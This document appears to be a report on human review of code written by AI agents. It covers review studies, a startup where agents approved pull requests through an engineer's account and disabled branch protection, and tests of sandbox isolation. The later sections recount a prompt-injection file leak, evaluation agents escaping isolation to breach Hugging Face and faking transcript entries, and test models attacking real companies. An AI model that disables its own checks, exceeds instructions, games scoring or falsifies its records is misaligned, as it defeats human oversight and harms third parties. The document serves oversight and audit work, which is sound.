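Attestation can show that a server is running the version a colleague approved, but this is worth little if the colleague never read the code. Researchers have analyzed hundreds of thousands of review conversations and asked hundreds of programmers how they review code. The results give a fair idea of how often people still help review AI-written code, but not of how many faults they catch.

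### What review achieved before coding agents

Programmers have long hoped to find more bugs in review than they do. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft and watched 17 people review code. Among the programmers, 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, the most common answer. Yet only 14% of the 570 review comments in the study were about defects, while twice as many were about making the code clearer or tidier. Most of the defects were small slips in logic, such as a condition that fails in an unusual case, and only five comments concerned security.

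Reviewers said the hardest part was understanding the change, especially why the author had made it. Of the programmers, 91% said they took longer to review files they didn't know, and 82% said people who knew the files gave different, usually deeper, feedback. Someone who had worked on the billing program for years might question a late charge after 20 days, while a newcomer might only suggest a better name for a variable.

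Counting comments doesn't show whether review improves the software. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) looked for a link between review and defects in three large open-source projects. They counted the defects fixed in each part of the software in the six months after a release, and used regression to allow for other likely causes, such as the part's size and earlier defects. Parts where more of the changes had been reviewed tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases studied.

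How much people took part in the review seemed to matter more. The researchers looked for changes that were approved only by their author, approved too quickly for anyone to have read them properly, or approved without discussion. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, they estimated five extra defects in a typical part where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes. Approval without discussion was associated with more defects in all three releases they could test. A later extension, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), also found a link between defects and the reviewers' expertise.

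Code with a recorded review could still have defects, though. In that release of Qt, every change had a recorded review in 87% of the parts that turned out to have defects, even though this was one of the two releases in which parts with more reviewed changes had significantly fewer defects.

These are correlations, and a team in a hurry may both write worse code and skip the discussion. But they suggest that the benefit of review depends on people who know the code and engage with the change. Coding agents could reduce this engagement without reducing the number of approvals.

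### How often people review agents' work

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for GitHub projects starred by at least 100 users. They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them (61.38%). Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.77% had only AI reviewers, 10.14% had only human reviewers, and 31.09% had both. People therefore reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

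Some of the same projects also had human-written pull requests in the data, and people didn't review those much more often, so AI authorship may not be the main reason for the lack of human review. The percentages below are shares of all pull requests in these projects, including those without a review.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
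| Only AI reviewers | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only human reviewers | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **Any human reviewer** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

People took part in recorded reviews of 2,896 of the 9,616 agent-written pull requests (30%) and 1,718 of the 5,574 human-written ones (31%). Because these rates are so close, the lack of human review in these projects seems to depend more on how each project works than on who wrote the code.

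However, this comparison covers less than a third of the agents' pull requests. The other 23,980 came from projects with no human-written pull requests. By subtraction, about 74% of these had no recorded review, and people helped review only about 10%. Perhaps many of these projects have a single owner who never had a reviewer and now merges an agent's work without review too. Or perhaps the owners stopped asking for reviews when they started using agents. The figures fit both explanations, so AI authorship may still have reduced review in these projects.

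Even where people took part in reviewing agent-written and human-written code equally often, they did so differently. Of the changes that were reviewed, 8% of the agent-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. About 26% of human comments on agent-written code told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of those on human-written code.

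Someone who reads the billing program, sees the mistake and tells the agent to change 20 days to 30 has reviewed the code, but Duma and colleagues' method would probably count this as steering the agent. It would count "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, even if the person who typed it had never opened the file. The researchers tried to separate remarks like this from detailed criticism but couldn't do so reliably.

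People also commented less on agents' work, making about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 human-written ones. These counts exclude instructions to agents and messages to other automated tools. The earlier research linked missing discussion to defects, so the difference might be a bad sign. But the study didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the agents may just have had easier tasks.

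### Why missing comments don't prove missing review

The data used by Duma and colleagues can't distinguish a silent approval from no review. If a colleague spent 20 minutes on the late-charge rule, found nothing wrong and approved it without commenting, the change would be counted as unreviewed. Duma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as proof that oversight has declined.

How a study defines review can matter more than who wrote the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that about 14% of merged human-written pull requests had no human review, compared with 69% in Duma and colleagues' data. The two teams studied different projects, and Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes and probably used a broader definition of review. The gap of 55 percentage points between these estimates for human-written code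 is a reason for caution about any single figure for agent-written code.

Agarwal and colleagues also followed projects over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen almost to 14%, the rate for human-written ones. Developers may have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then become more careful. Duma and colleagues used a dataset that first appeared in July 2025, so their data may come from the period when people reviewed agents' pull requests least.

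Part of the improvement may come from people checking the work of agents they launched themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had launched the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Separation of duties treats the developer who launched an agent as the author, and by that standard agents' work gets less independent review than human work, even though people often look at it. If that developer counted as an independent reviewer, agents' work would get more.

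Other research suggests that reviewers become less careful over time. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents' pull requests. Both trends could be real, since a project can send more changes to human reviewers while each reviewer pays less attention. That drop in attention would resemble what Anthropic found with permission prompts.

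Some review also happens before a pull request exists. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) is a manual study of 364 merged agent-written pull requests, excluding those on which only bots had commented. In 79.1% of them, the reviewer neither changed the code directly nor asked for a revision that the agent then made. Reviewers had visibly shaped the result in only 15.4%.

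Reviewers had shaped 29 of the 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent, but only one of the 167 from Codex. Peralta and colleagues think the projects' own habits explain much of the difference between agents. The products may matter too, because a Codex cloud customer could correct the 20-day rule before opening a pull request and leave no trace on GitHub. The evidence would then be in the session record, which OpenAI stores.

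Rejections are also hard to interpret. Of 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% had visible technical failures, and 31.2% were rejected for other reasons, such as duplicating someone else's work. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. In some of these cases, a reviewer may have found a serious bug and closed the request without explaining why.

### What reviewers comment on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of review conversations, collected 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. A person started the review of agent-written code in only 6,519 of them (2.3%). In more than half, an AI reviewed code that a person had submitted. The researchers chose projects with at least 100 pull requests that AI had reviewed, so these shares are weak evidence of how common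 human review is elsewhere.

When people reviewed agents' code, the conversations were 11.8% longer on average. Reviewers may have looked harder, but some of the extra messages had little to do with finding bugs. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one when the reviewer asked where it was. Exchanges like this take up reviewers' time and make the review look thorough.

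Human review of agents' code is probably much more effective than another figure makes it look. A related change followed in 47.6% of conversations when people reviewed human-written code, but in 17.5% when they reviewed agent-written code. The 17.5% counts only changes made after the reviewer's first turn and before the agent replied. The agent replied in about two-thirds of the conversations, and any change after that isn't counted. Among the conversations that ended without a reply from the agent, about half led to a change, which is close to the rate for human-written code.

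The clearest difference is that reviewers asked agents fewer questions. Requests for an explanation made up 31% of comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers of agents' code more often suggested a change without asking a question or saying what was wrong (32.6% against 11.7%). That may be efficient, since an agent will usually do what it is told, but a question like "Why 20 days?" could expose the mistake even if the reviewer had never read the contract. An agent can answer such a question, but it may give a convincing reason for a wrong rule.

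Zhong and colleagues found only small differences between the defects reviewers reported in agents' code and in people's code. About half of all human comments suggested improvements, whether a person or an agent had written the code. The defects reported in agents' code included somewhat more functional faults and fewer logical ones. Peralta and colleagues found that corrections mostly concerned missing tests, automated checks and the project's conventions, and seldom the code's main function.

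None of this shows how many faults the reviewers missed, because a fault appears in these data only if somebody mentions it. If reviewers comment on 10 faults in a project, the agents may have made 11 or 100.

### What reviewers report about themselves

Surveys can cover decisions that leave no trace on GitHub. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. Most had real experience of agents' work, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

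Respondents said they were stricter with AI-written changes. About 65% trusted them less at the start, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they were uncertain about part of a change and had no time to resolve it, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, 55.2% were most often satisfied by reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes, which seems wise since the same agent may have written both the code and the tests.

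For AI-written changes, 29.3% of respondents also said they commonly paused a review because it was unclear who owned the code and would answer for it, about twice the share for human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to ask what makes reviewers willing to spend time on an AI-written change. Respondents wanted a small change with a clear reason, evidence beyond passing automatic tests, and a person who would respond to questions and maintain the code afterwards. Without these, the reviewer had to do work that the contributor should have done.

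But reviewers may be less careful than they say. The researchers invited several thousand developers by email and others through LinkedIn, and those who care most about review were probably more likely to answer. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was harder to understand. A reviewer who distrusts AI could still approve a complicated late-charge rule that is wrong.

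In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). The survey questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

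The next answers make that figure less reassuring. Most (58%) said they understand the intention of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A reviewer who understood only the intention of the billing program would know that it adds a charge to late invoices, but might never notice how many days late an invoice must be before the charge is added.

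CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe their human reviewers can't keep up, which is a reason for caution about the answers on workload. The 82% is less suspect, because a company selling automated review has little reason to exaggerate how much people still do by hand. But it may include developers who check only the work of their own agents, and it doesn't measure the results of the reviews. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track the defects that reach users, so most probably can't tell whether their reviews work.

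The survey's 82% and the GitHub study's 16% don't necessarily conflict. A company can require an approval for every change, while a volunteer project may let its owner merge without one. Survey respondents described their organizations' habits and the GitHub study counted comments, so the two methods would give different results even if the habits were identical.

### What public repositories leave out

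Nearly all the direct observations come from public GitHub projects, most of them popular enough to have at least 100 stars. Private companies don't publish their pull requests. Company reviewers are paid, may know the customers and sometimes have to follow rules about who approves a change, so they could review much more carefully than volunteers. They could also be under more pressure to approve quickly. Public data can't show which effect is larger.

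Applications that a provider both writes and hosts are even harder for researchers to see. If an owner asks Lovable for a billing application and publishes it without connecting a repository, there is no pull request to count. Counts of unreviewed pull requests therefore leave out many of the people least able to read code, and probably miss much of the code that nobody reads.

### An experiment that would answer the question

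Researchers could learn much more by planting known faults in code and seeing who finds them. They would take a large set of changes written by coding agents and put one fault in each of half of them. One faulty change might add the late charge after 20 days, another might make an exception for one customer, and a third might show a client someone else's invoices. Mistakes that agents have really made would be best, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

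The researchers would then assign the changes at random to reviewers who have the contract but didn't instruct the agent. Random assignment would prevent the problem in the GitHub studies, where agents may get easier tasks and maintainers choose what to look at. Each reviewer would belong to one of four groups:

| | Without the session record | With the session record |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the code** | Sees the running program and the agent's summary | Can also see what the agent did and why, with the code removed |
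| **With the code** | Can read the change, as in ordinary review | Can compare the change with the instructions and actions behind it |

The top left group would be much like the owner of a hosted application who never opens the code. If this group caught nearly as many faults as the others, the critics would have a much weaker case for demanding access as a way to find bugs. The session record could help reviewers by showing that nobody asked for 20 days, but it could also mislead them if the agent's confident explanation persuaded them that 20 days was right.

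The researchers should count the faults each group catches, the sound changes it wrongly blocks and the time it spends. They should also run a good AI reviewer on every change, to see which faults only people catch. Suppose the AI catches 70 of 100 faults and people catch 40. Dropping the human reviewers would let five more faults through if the AI also catches 35 of those 40, but 25 more if it catches only 15 of them.

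To have a good chance of telling a 40% catch rate from a 50% one, the experiment would need each of its four groups to review roughly 390 faulty changes, or about 1,560 in total. If every reviewer handled ten faulty and ten sound changes, this would take 156 people. The real number should be somewhat higher because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. Companies could reduce this problem by getting employees' general consent in advance, then mixing the planted faults into several months of ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any faulty change from reaching customers. They could also see whether reviewers catch fewer faults in the fifth month than in the first.

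## Does an approval record show that a person decided?

Studies of code review usually assume that an approval from a colleague's account came from the colleague. GitHub records which account approved a change, which version it approved and when. If a coding agent can use the account, the same record could mean that the colleague spent 20 minutes reviewing the change, or that an agent approved it with one command and the colleague never looked at it.

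In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often agents gave such approvals at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lending funds. Manji is the company's technical lead and directed most of the agents himself.

### Three engineers and their agents

Bashi AI has three engineers, a lead and two colleagues. The lead ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, one organized the work and carried out merges, and another reviewed the colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals. The sessions had no GitHub accounts of their own and used the lead's, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the rules that protected the main branch. The colleagues used agents through their own accounts.

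Prospective clients wanted to know how Bashi AI would protect their documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accounting firm reports on a company's controls over customer data. To show that it controlled changes to its software, Bashi AI required that each change pass an automated test and receive approval from an account other than the author's before it could enter the main branch or go live. GitHub enforced the rule through branch protection, which blocks a merge until it meets certain conditions.

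The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and links 657 of them (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. Manji inferred the link for the other 428 because they came from the lead's account, and saved transcripts showed that an agent had opened 330 of the 342 he could check.

From October 3, all 263 merges to the main branch, excluding routine updates by a bot, followed the rule, with a valid approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent had used the lead's account to submit the only such approval. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried agent markers. GitHub showed one engineer approving another's work in these cases, but an agent had helped write the change and an agent had submitted the approval.

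The team had started working under the rule on September 28. From then until the study ended, the lead's account approved 86 of the colleagues' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval.

The agents were doing what the lead had set them up to do. The reviewing agent examined a change, checked that the tests had passed on the latest version, and approved it. Sometimes the lead had made the decision and the agent only passed it on. At other times he left the decision to agents he had told to review the change critically. He did not record which approvals were which, so nobody can now work out how many merges no person decided on, but the number could be well below 71.

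The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts, but this doesn't show that an engineer read the code. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. When Manji asked both engineers to rate, out of five, whether they had read and understood every changed line, one answered 3 and the other 4.

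Even when a person decided, the record could omit part of the decision. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix.

### Review can weaken without provider hosting

The company ran these agents itself. Anthropic supplied the model, but the engineers had all the code, and the lead had the transcripts of his agents' sessions on his own computer. Independent review still weakened because the lead handed some of the decisions to agents. Moving a provider-hosted project to the customer's machines would therefore not rule out the same problem.

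The company could see the problem because it had the transcripts. In GitHub's records alone, the 71 merges look like ordinary reviews by a senior colleague, and a researcher counting human reviews would probably have included them. But the transcripts went back only to September 14 because of Claude Code's 30-day limit. If a provider had hosted the agents, the company might have needed the provider's help to discover the problem.

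The 27% comes from one small company, so it is weak evidence about others. Full enforcement lasted two weeks. The lead studied his own team and chose which incidents to record. He also manages the two people who answered the survey, so they may have held back criticism. Claude helped him analyze the data and write the paper.

Still, a company preparing for an audit has little reason to exaggerate how many approvals its agents gave. The main numbers also come from matching commands in the transcripts with GitHub events, not from anyone's memory. A manual check of 15 matched approvals found that all 15 were correct. The basic weakness doesn't depend on the sample, because GitHub will record an agent's approval as the person's at any company where agents use people's accounts.

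### Checking one change, step by step

Manji also tested whether each merge had the evidence that the rule required. He used GitHub's stored records and didn't assume that branch protection had worked. For one pull request, the check goes like this:

1. Find the last version of the change before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that version, from an account other than the author's. It must have come before the merge and still stand.
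3. Find the latest run of the required test on that version that started before the merge. It must have passed and finished before the merge too.
4. If both the approval and the test meet these conditions, the merge passes.

Here are two invented changes to the billing program:

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Author's agent pushes the last version | 10:00 | 10:22 |
| Colleague's account approves | 10:20, the last version | 10:20, the version before it |
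| Test runs on the last version | 10:02 to 10:09, passes | 10:23 to 10:30, passes |
| Merge | 10:35 | 10:35 |
| **Result** | **Passes** | **Fails** |

Change B fails because the agent pushed another edit two minutes after the approval. Nobody approved that edit, which might have corrected a spelling mistake or changed 30 days to 20. The successful test doesn't replace the missing approval. If the test on change A had finished at 10:36, that merge would have failed as well, even though the code was fine.

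On Bashi AI's main branch, a new version of a change cancelled any earlier approval, which would normally have blocked change B. The check is therefore most useful for finding merges that bypassed branch protection. Checking the whole history took only about a thousand GitHub requests, so a team could easily run the check every night.

Change A would pass even if an agent had approved it through the colleague's account. The check compares accounts, versions and times, none of which shows who made the decision.

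### Where enforcement lapsed

Before September 28, administrators could merge without an approval, and 103 of 391 merges passed the check. Over the next five days, 41 of 59 passed. From October 3, 267 of 273 passed, and the six failures were all on working branches that the rule didn't cover.

Most of the lapses after September 28 happened because an agent had switched enforcement off. During an urgent security repair, a script turned it off just before each merge and back on immediately afterwards. Another script misread the test results and logged four changes as having passed when they hadn't, and with enforcement off, nothing else could stop them.

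The six later failures came from a chain of eight pull requests, each built on the one before. An agent merged seven of them into working branches in 58 seconds. In six of these merges, the approval was for an earlier version of the code, and the test on the new version hadn't started. This broke no rule, and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main branch, where the test also passed. But the history lists the lead as the person who made the seven merges, although an agent planned and carried them out.

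Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. Because the agents shared an administrator's account, they could approve a change and also remove the approval requirement.

Written instructions were a weak substitute for limits on the account. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The lead wrote 45 standing corrections for later sessions to follow, but 35 of them existed only as text. A careless person with a script could have caused all these failures, but agents at Bashi AI ran such scripts many times a day.

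### What SOC 2 and PCI DSS ask for

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm writes a report that the company can show to its customers (arc42, *SOC 2*). The audit doesn't produce a pass certificate. The criterion for software changes, CC8.1, requires that the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements" them, as quoted in Kirkpatrick's *SOC 2 Academy* (2019). It doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change, or two people to be involved.

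According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 revision of the guidance accompanying the criteria goes further, stressing separation of duties so that nobody can approve or test their own work. It's unclear how this applies when one Claude session approves a change written by another. The sessions have separate instructions, and at Bashi AI they worked for different engineers, but they may share blind spots.

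An agent's approval could therefore fit the wording of CC8.1. The bigger problem for a company like Bashi AI is probably how it describes its own controls. If it tells the auditor that a second engineer approves every change, but an agent approves some of them, it isn't operating the control it described. Manji expects an auditor to look at changes that went live, which included 43 of the 71 merges by the end of the study, and to assume he approved them himself. He proposes telling the auditor about the agent's approvals and keeping a record that a person with authority took responsibility for each decision. No auditor has yet said whether that would be enough.

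SOC 2's guidance also calls for a process for emergency changes, as Hicomply (2023) notes. In the five days before October 3, while enforcement was off, 17 merges into the main branch or the live version broke Bashi AI's rule. The company approved 13 of them afterwards, and those will be easier to defend than the four it never approved.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is more specific. It isn't in the Bashi AI study, but it could apply to a billing program that takes card payments. Companies must review their own software before release, either manually, with automated tools or both. For manual reviews, the rule as reproduced by WithPCI, an unofficial online guide, requires reviewers to be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about code review and secure programming. Management must also approve the change.

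An agent isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, so its approval shouldn't count as a manual review. PCI SSC's *Just published PCI DSS v4.0.1* says that this version added no requirements, so the rule dates from version 4.0 in 2022 or earlier. Coding agents were not yet in common use, and the rule was almost certainly written with people in mind.

But the rule about individuals doesn't apply if the company describes the agent's work as an automated review. So the same review could be proper or improper under PCI DSS, depending on whether the company presents it as a machine's work or a person's.

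Manual review also takes more people than a small team may expect. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that someone formally responsible for releases can count as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the change. A company relying on this option would need three people for every change, which is everyone on Bashi AI's engineering team.

### Agents that approve under their own names

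GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* said that developers would always make the final decision on a merge. Since September 1, 2026, however, administrators have been able to let Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, approve pull requests, and its approval can count toward the number a project requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as a public preview that is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new version of the code cancels Copilot's approval just as it would a person's.

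If a project requires one approval and turns this feature on, a change can reach the main branch without anyone but its author having looked at it. But Copilot approves under its own name, so an auditor can at least see that the approval came from Copilot. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a notice from November 6, announced labels that let other software identify Copilot's reviews. A company could use them to count the merges that only Copilot approved, a number Bashi AI had to reconstruct from transcripts.

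GitHub says that Copilot reads a project's written guidance from the branch under review, so that people can try out new guidance before merging it. This is a weakness, because a coding agent could change the late-charge rule and, in the same pull request, tell Copilot to ignore late charges. A cautious administrator would not let Copilot approve changes to its own guidance files.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a similar service, in beta, on November 23. Claude can approve routine changes if a team's written policy allows it. A separate agent fixes problems in pull requests and is designed not to approve or merge them. Claude reads the policy from the project's default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the policy that applies to it.

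The policy can require more people for riskier code, such as two for billing. But the author can be one of them, so if the policy requires only one person, there may be no second reader. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* points this out, along with several other ways a change can merge without independent human review. If the policy requires nobody, a change that a bot wrote can merge before any person has seen it. Claude can also approve a change that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed, unless the team requires a review first.

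### Separate identities and a record of the decision

The first remedy for Bashi AI's problem is to give agents their own accounts. People who disagree about human review can agree on this. Monperrus, who wants agents to replace most human reviewers, also wants each reviewing agent to have a cryptographically signed identity and its own entries in the audit log.

Separate accounts aren't enough. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it review them, so one agent could approve another's work and satisfy a rule that only requires a different account. The rule has to specify whose approvals count. Manji suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring one of them to approve each change. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes another option, a setting that requires approvals from a named team for chosen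 files. The company would have to keep agents off that team.

Next, the company needs a record of who decided. An agent's note that the lead approved a change is weak evidence, because the agent could write it whether or not it was true. An approval that the lead gives through an account no agent can use is much stronger evidence. He may have to keep that login off the computers where his agents run, since an agent might otherwise find and use it.

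The lead's 86 approvals over the 15 working days from September 28 to October 16 average about six a day. Pressing the button six times takes a minute or two, but reading six changes properly could take most of the morning.

The company should also write down what an approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. That is a human decision but not independent human review, which requires the person to read the code. Someone who only checks the agents' findings may never see what the agents missed. Both engineers thought their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them ran a test that had passed on the company's automated system, and it failed three times out of five.

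Finally, agents shouldn't be able to change the controls they work under. They could still write code, open pull requests and merge changes that people had approved, but only people could change the branch protection settings. The company would log each change to those settings and the reason for it. This would have prevented most of the lapses in the days before October 3.

These remedies are sensible but mostly untried. Of the eight items on Manji's checklist, Bashi AI had only one in place during the study, a merge script that reads the correct test result. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead's account, although the company planned to give them their own accounts before the audit. Even if all eight work, they can only show that a person pressed the button. A tired engineer can approve a 20-day charge from a secure account without reading it, much as most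 of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

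## How well does provider isolation hold?

When people approve changes without reading them, more depends on the sandbox around the agent. The sandbox should stop the agent from sending client records to a stranger or breaking into another company's computers, though it can't correct the late-charge rule. In 2026 a security company tested Anthropic's hosted sandbox from the inside. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that year that their agents had attacked real companies during tests.

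### Pluto Security's tests

For its April 2026 review of Claude Managed Agents, Pluto Security set up a session that allowed only one address, which belonged to GitHub. All its attempts to get around the limit failed. The sandbox could reach the internet only through Anthropic's proxy, which blocked addresses that weren't on its list, and a separate firewall blocked traffic that avoided the proxy. The agent couldn't read credentials stored in the vault, but it could read a key that the customer had put anywhere else, such as in the agent's instructions.

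The proxy's list contained seven addresses, not one. Anthropic had added six for its own purposes, apparently including error reports and software updates, and didn't show them in the settings it returned to the customer. Code inside the sandbox could read the full list, so an attacker who controlled the agent could have known more about the network limits than the customer did. The extra addresses probably caused no harm, but a company that told its auditor the agent could contact only GitHub would have been wrong.

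The permissive default settings were a bigger weakness, because the network limits, which held up well, did not protect customers who left internet access unrestricted. In a later guide, Pluto Security called switching to limited networking the most effective change a customer could make.

Security companies have more reason to report holes than to praise a product, which makes the favorable findings fairly convincing. But the published tests focused on network and credentials, and included no serious attempt to break out of the container through gVisor.

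By late November, Anthropic had improved its advice on internet access more than its defaults. It now explains the risks of open access at length and recommends the limited setting unless the agent needs sites that the customer can't list in advance. But according to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments that developers create through the API still start with unrestricted access. Environments created through Anthropic's Claude Studio start with limited access, as does Claude Code on the web.

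Anthropic's *Permission policies* says the built-in tools still run without approval by default. Customers can now choose a setting under which Anthropic's server checks each action and allows it, refuses it or asks the customer.

Anthropic's page on network settings doesn't mention the six extra addresses, and it says that a sandbox with an empty list can't reach any address. Anthropic may have removed the six, or the page may leave them out. Someone would have to repeat Pluto Security's test to find out.

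### A leak through an approved address

Claude Cowork, the desktop agent, has to contact Anthropic to work, so its sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's address. An outsider showed that data could leak through this route. According to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to an allowed address.

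Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but concluded that allowing a destination allows everything anyone can do there. Its proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own pass, so a request made with an attacker's key fails.

Suppose a company lets its billing agent contact an email service to test payment reminders. The agent could also use that service to send the whole client list to any email address. To prevent this, the company would have to limit what the agent can do with the service, for example by giving it an account that can send email only to one test address.

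Managed Agents customers face the same issue when they let the sandbox install packages. One setting lets the sandbox reach 36 addresses, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. People also upload files to these sites, though a customer may think of the setting only as permission to download software.

Sometimes the filter is faulty. In October 2026 AIR, a security start-up, reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted product for running code in isolation. The flaw could have let agents send data outside the approved network, according to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026). The finding comes from AIR's own demonstration and doesn't show that anyone lost data.

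The network filter was the weak part in both cases. Anthropic says the established isolation tools held across its products, while its own additions had flaws. If this is true of other providers, outside testers should probably spend most of their time on the parts each provider built itself.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to isolate them from each other and the internet. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal service, and some found ways to use it to communicate and get online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face,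 a site where people share AI models and data.

More than one barrier failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on July 9. The network controls stopped one from going online directly, but it got out through flaws in the package service. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

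METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Most agents already had the answer but were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

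OpenAI also missed chances to stop them. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the tests but advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI rebuilt the package service after it failed in early July, then resumed the tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

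Isolation held better on Modal, a commercial cloud platform. Agents took control of a customer's application that didn't require a login and used it to launch further attacks, but Modal says they didn't break the isolation between that customer's container and the rest of the platform. A provider's other customers rely on this kind of isolation.

METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some faked entries, all on a small scale. Agents had made the record show one command when they had run another. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a session record to learn why an agent changed 30 days to 20. Storing the record outside the sandbox doesn't help if the information sent from the sandbox is false.

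METR's account is the best outside evidence about the incident, but its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own cluster, so that part of the story relies on what OpenAI has said.

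### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access and told it to break into a fictional target. But an environment built by Irregular, a testing partner, was misconfigured, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking through a barrier.

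In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic initially reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

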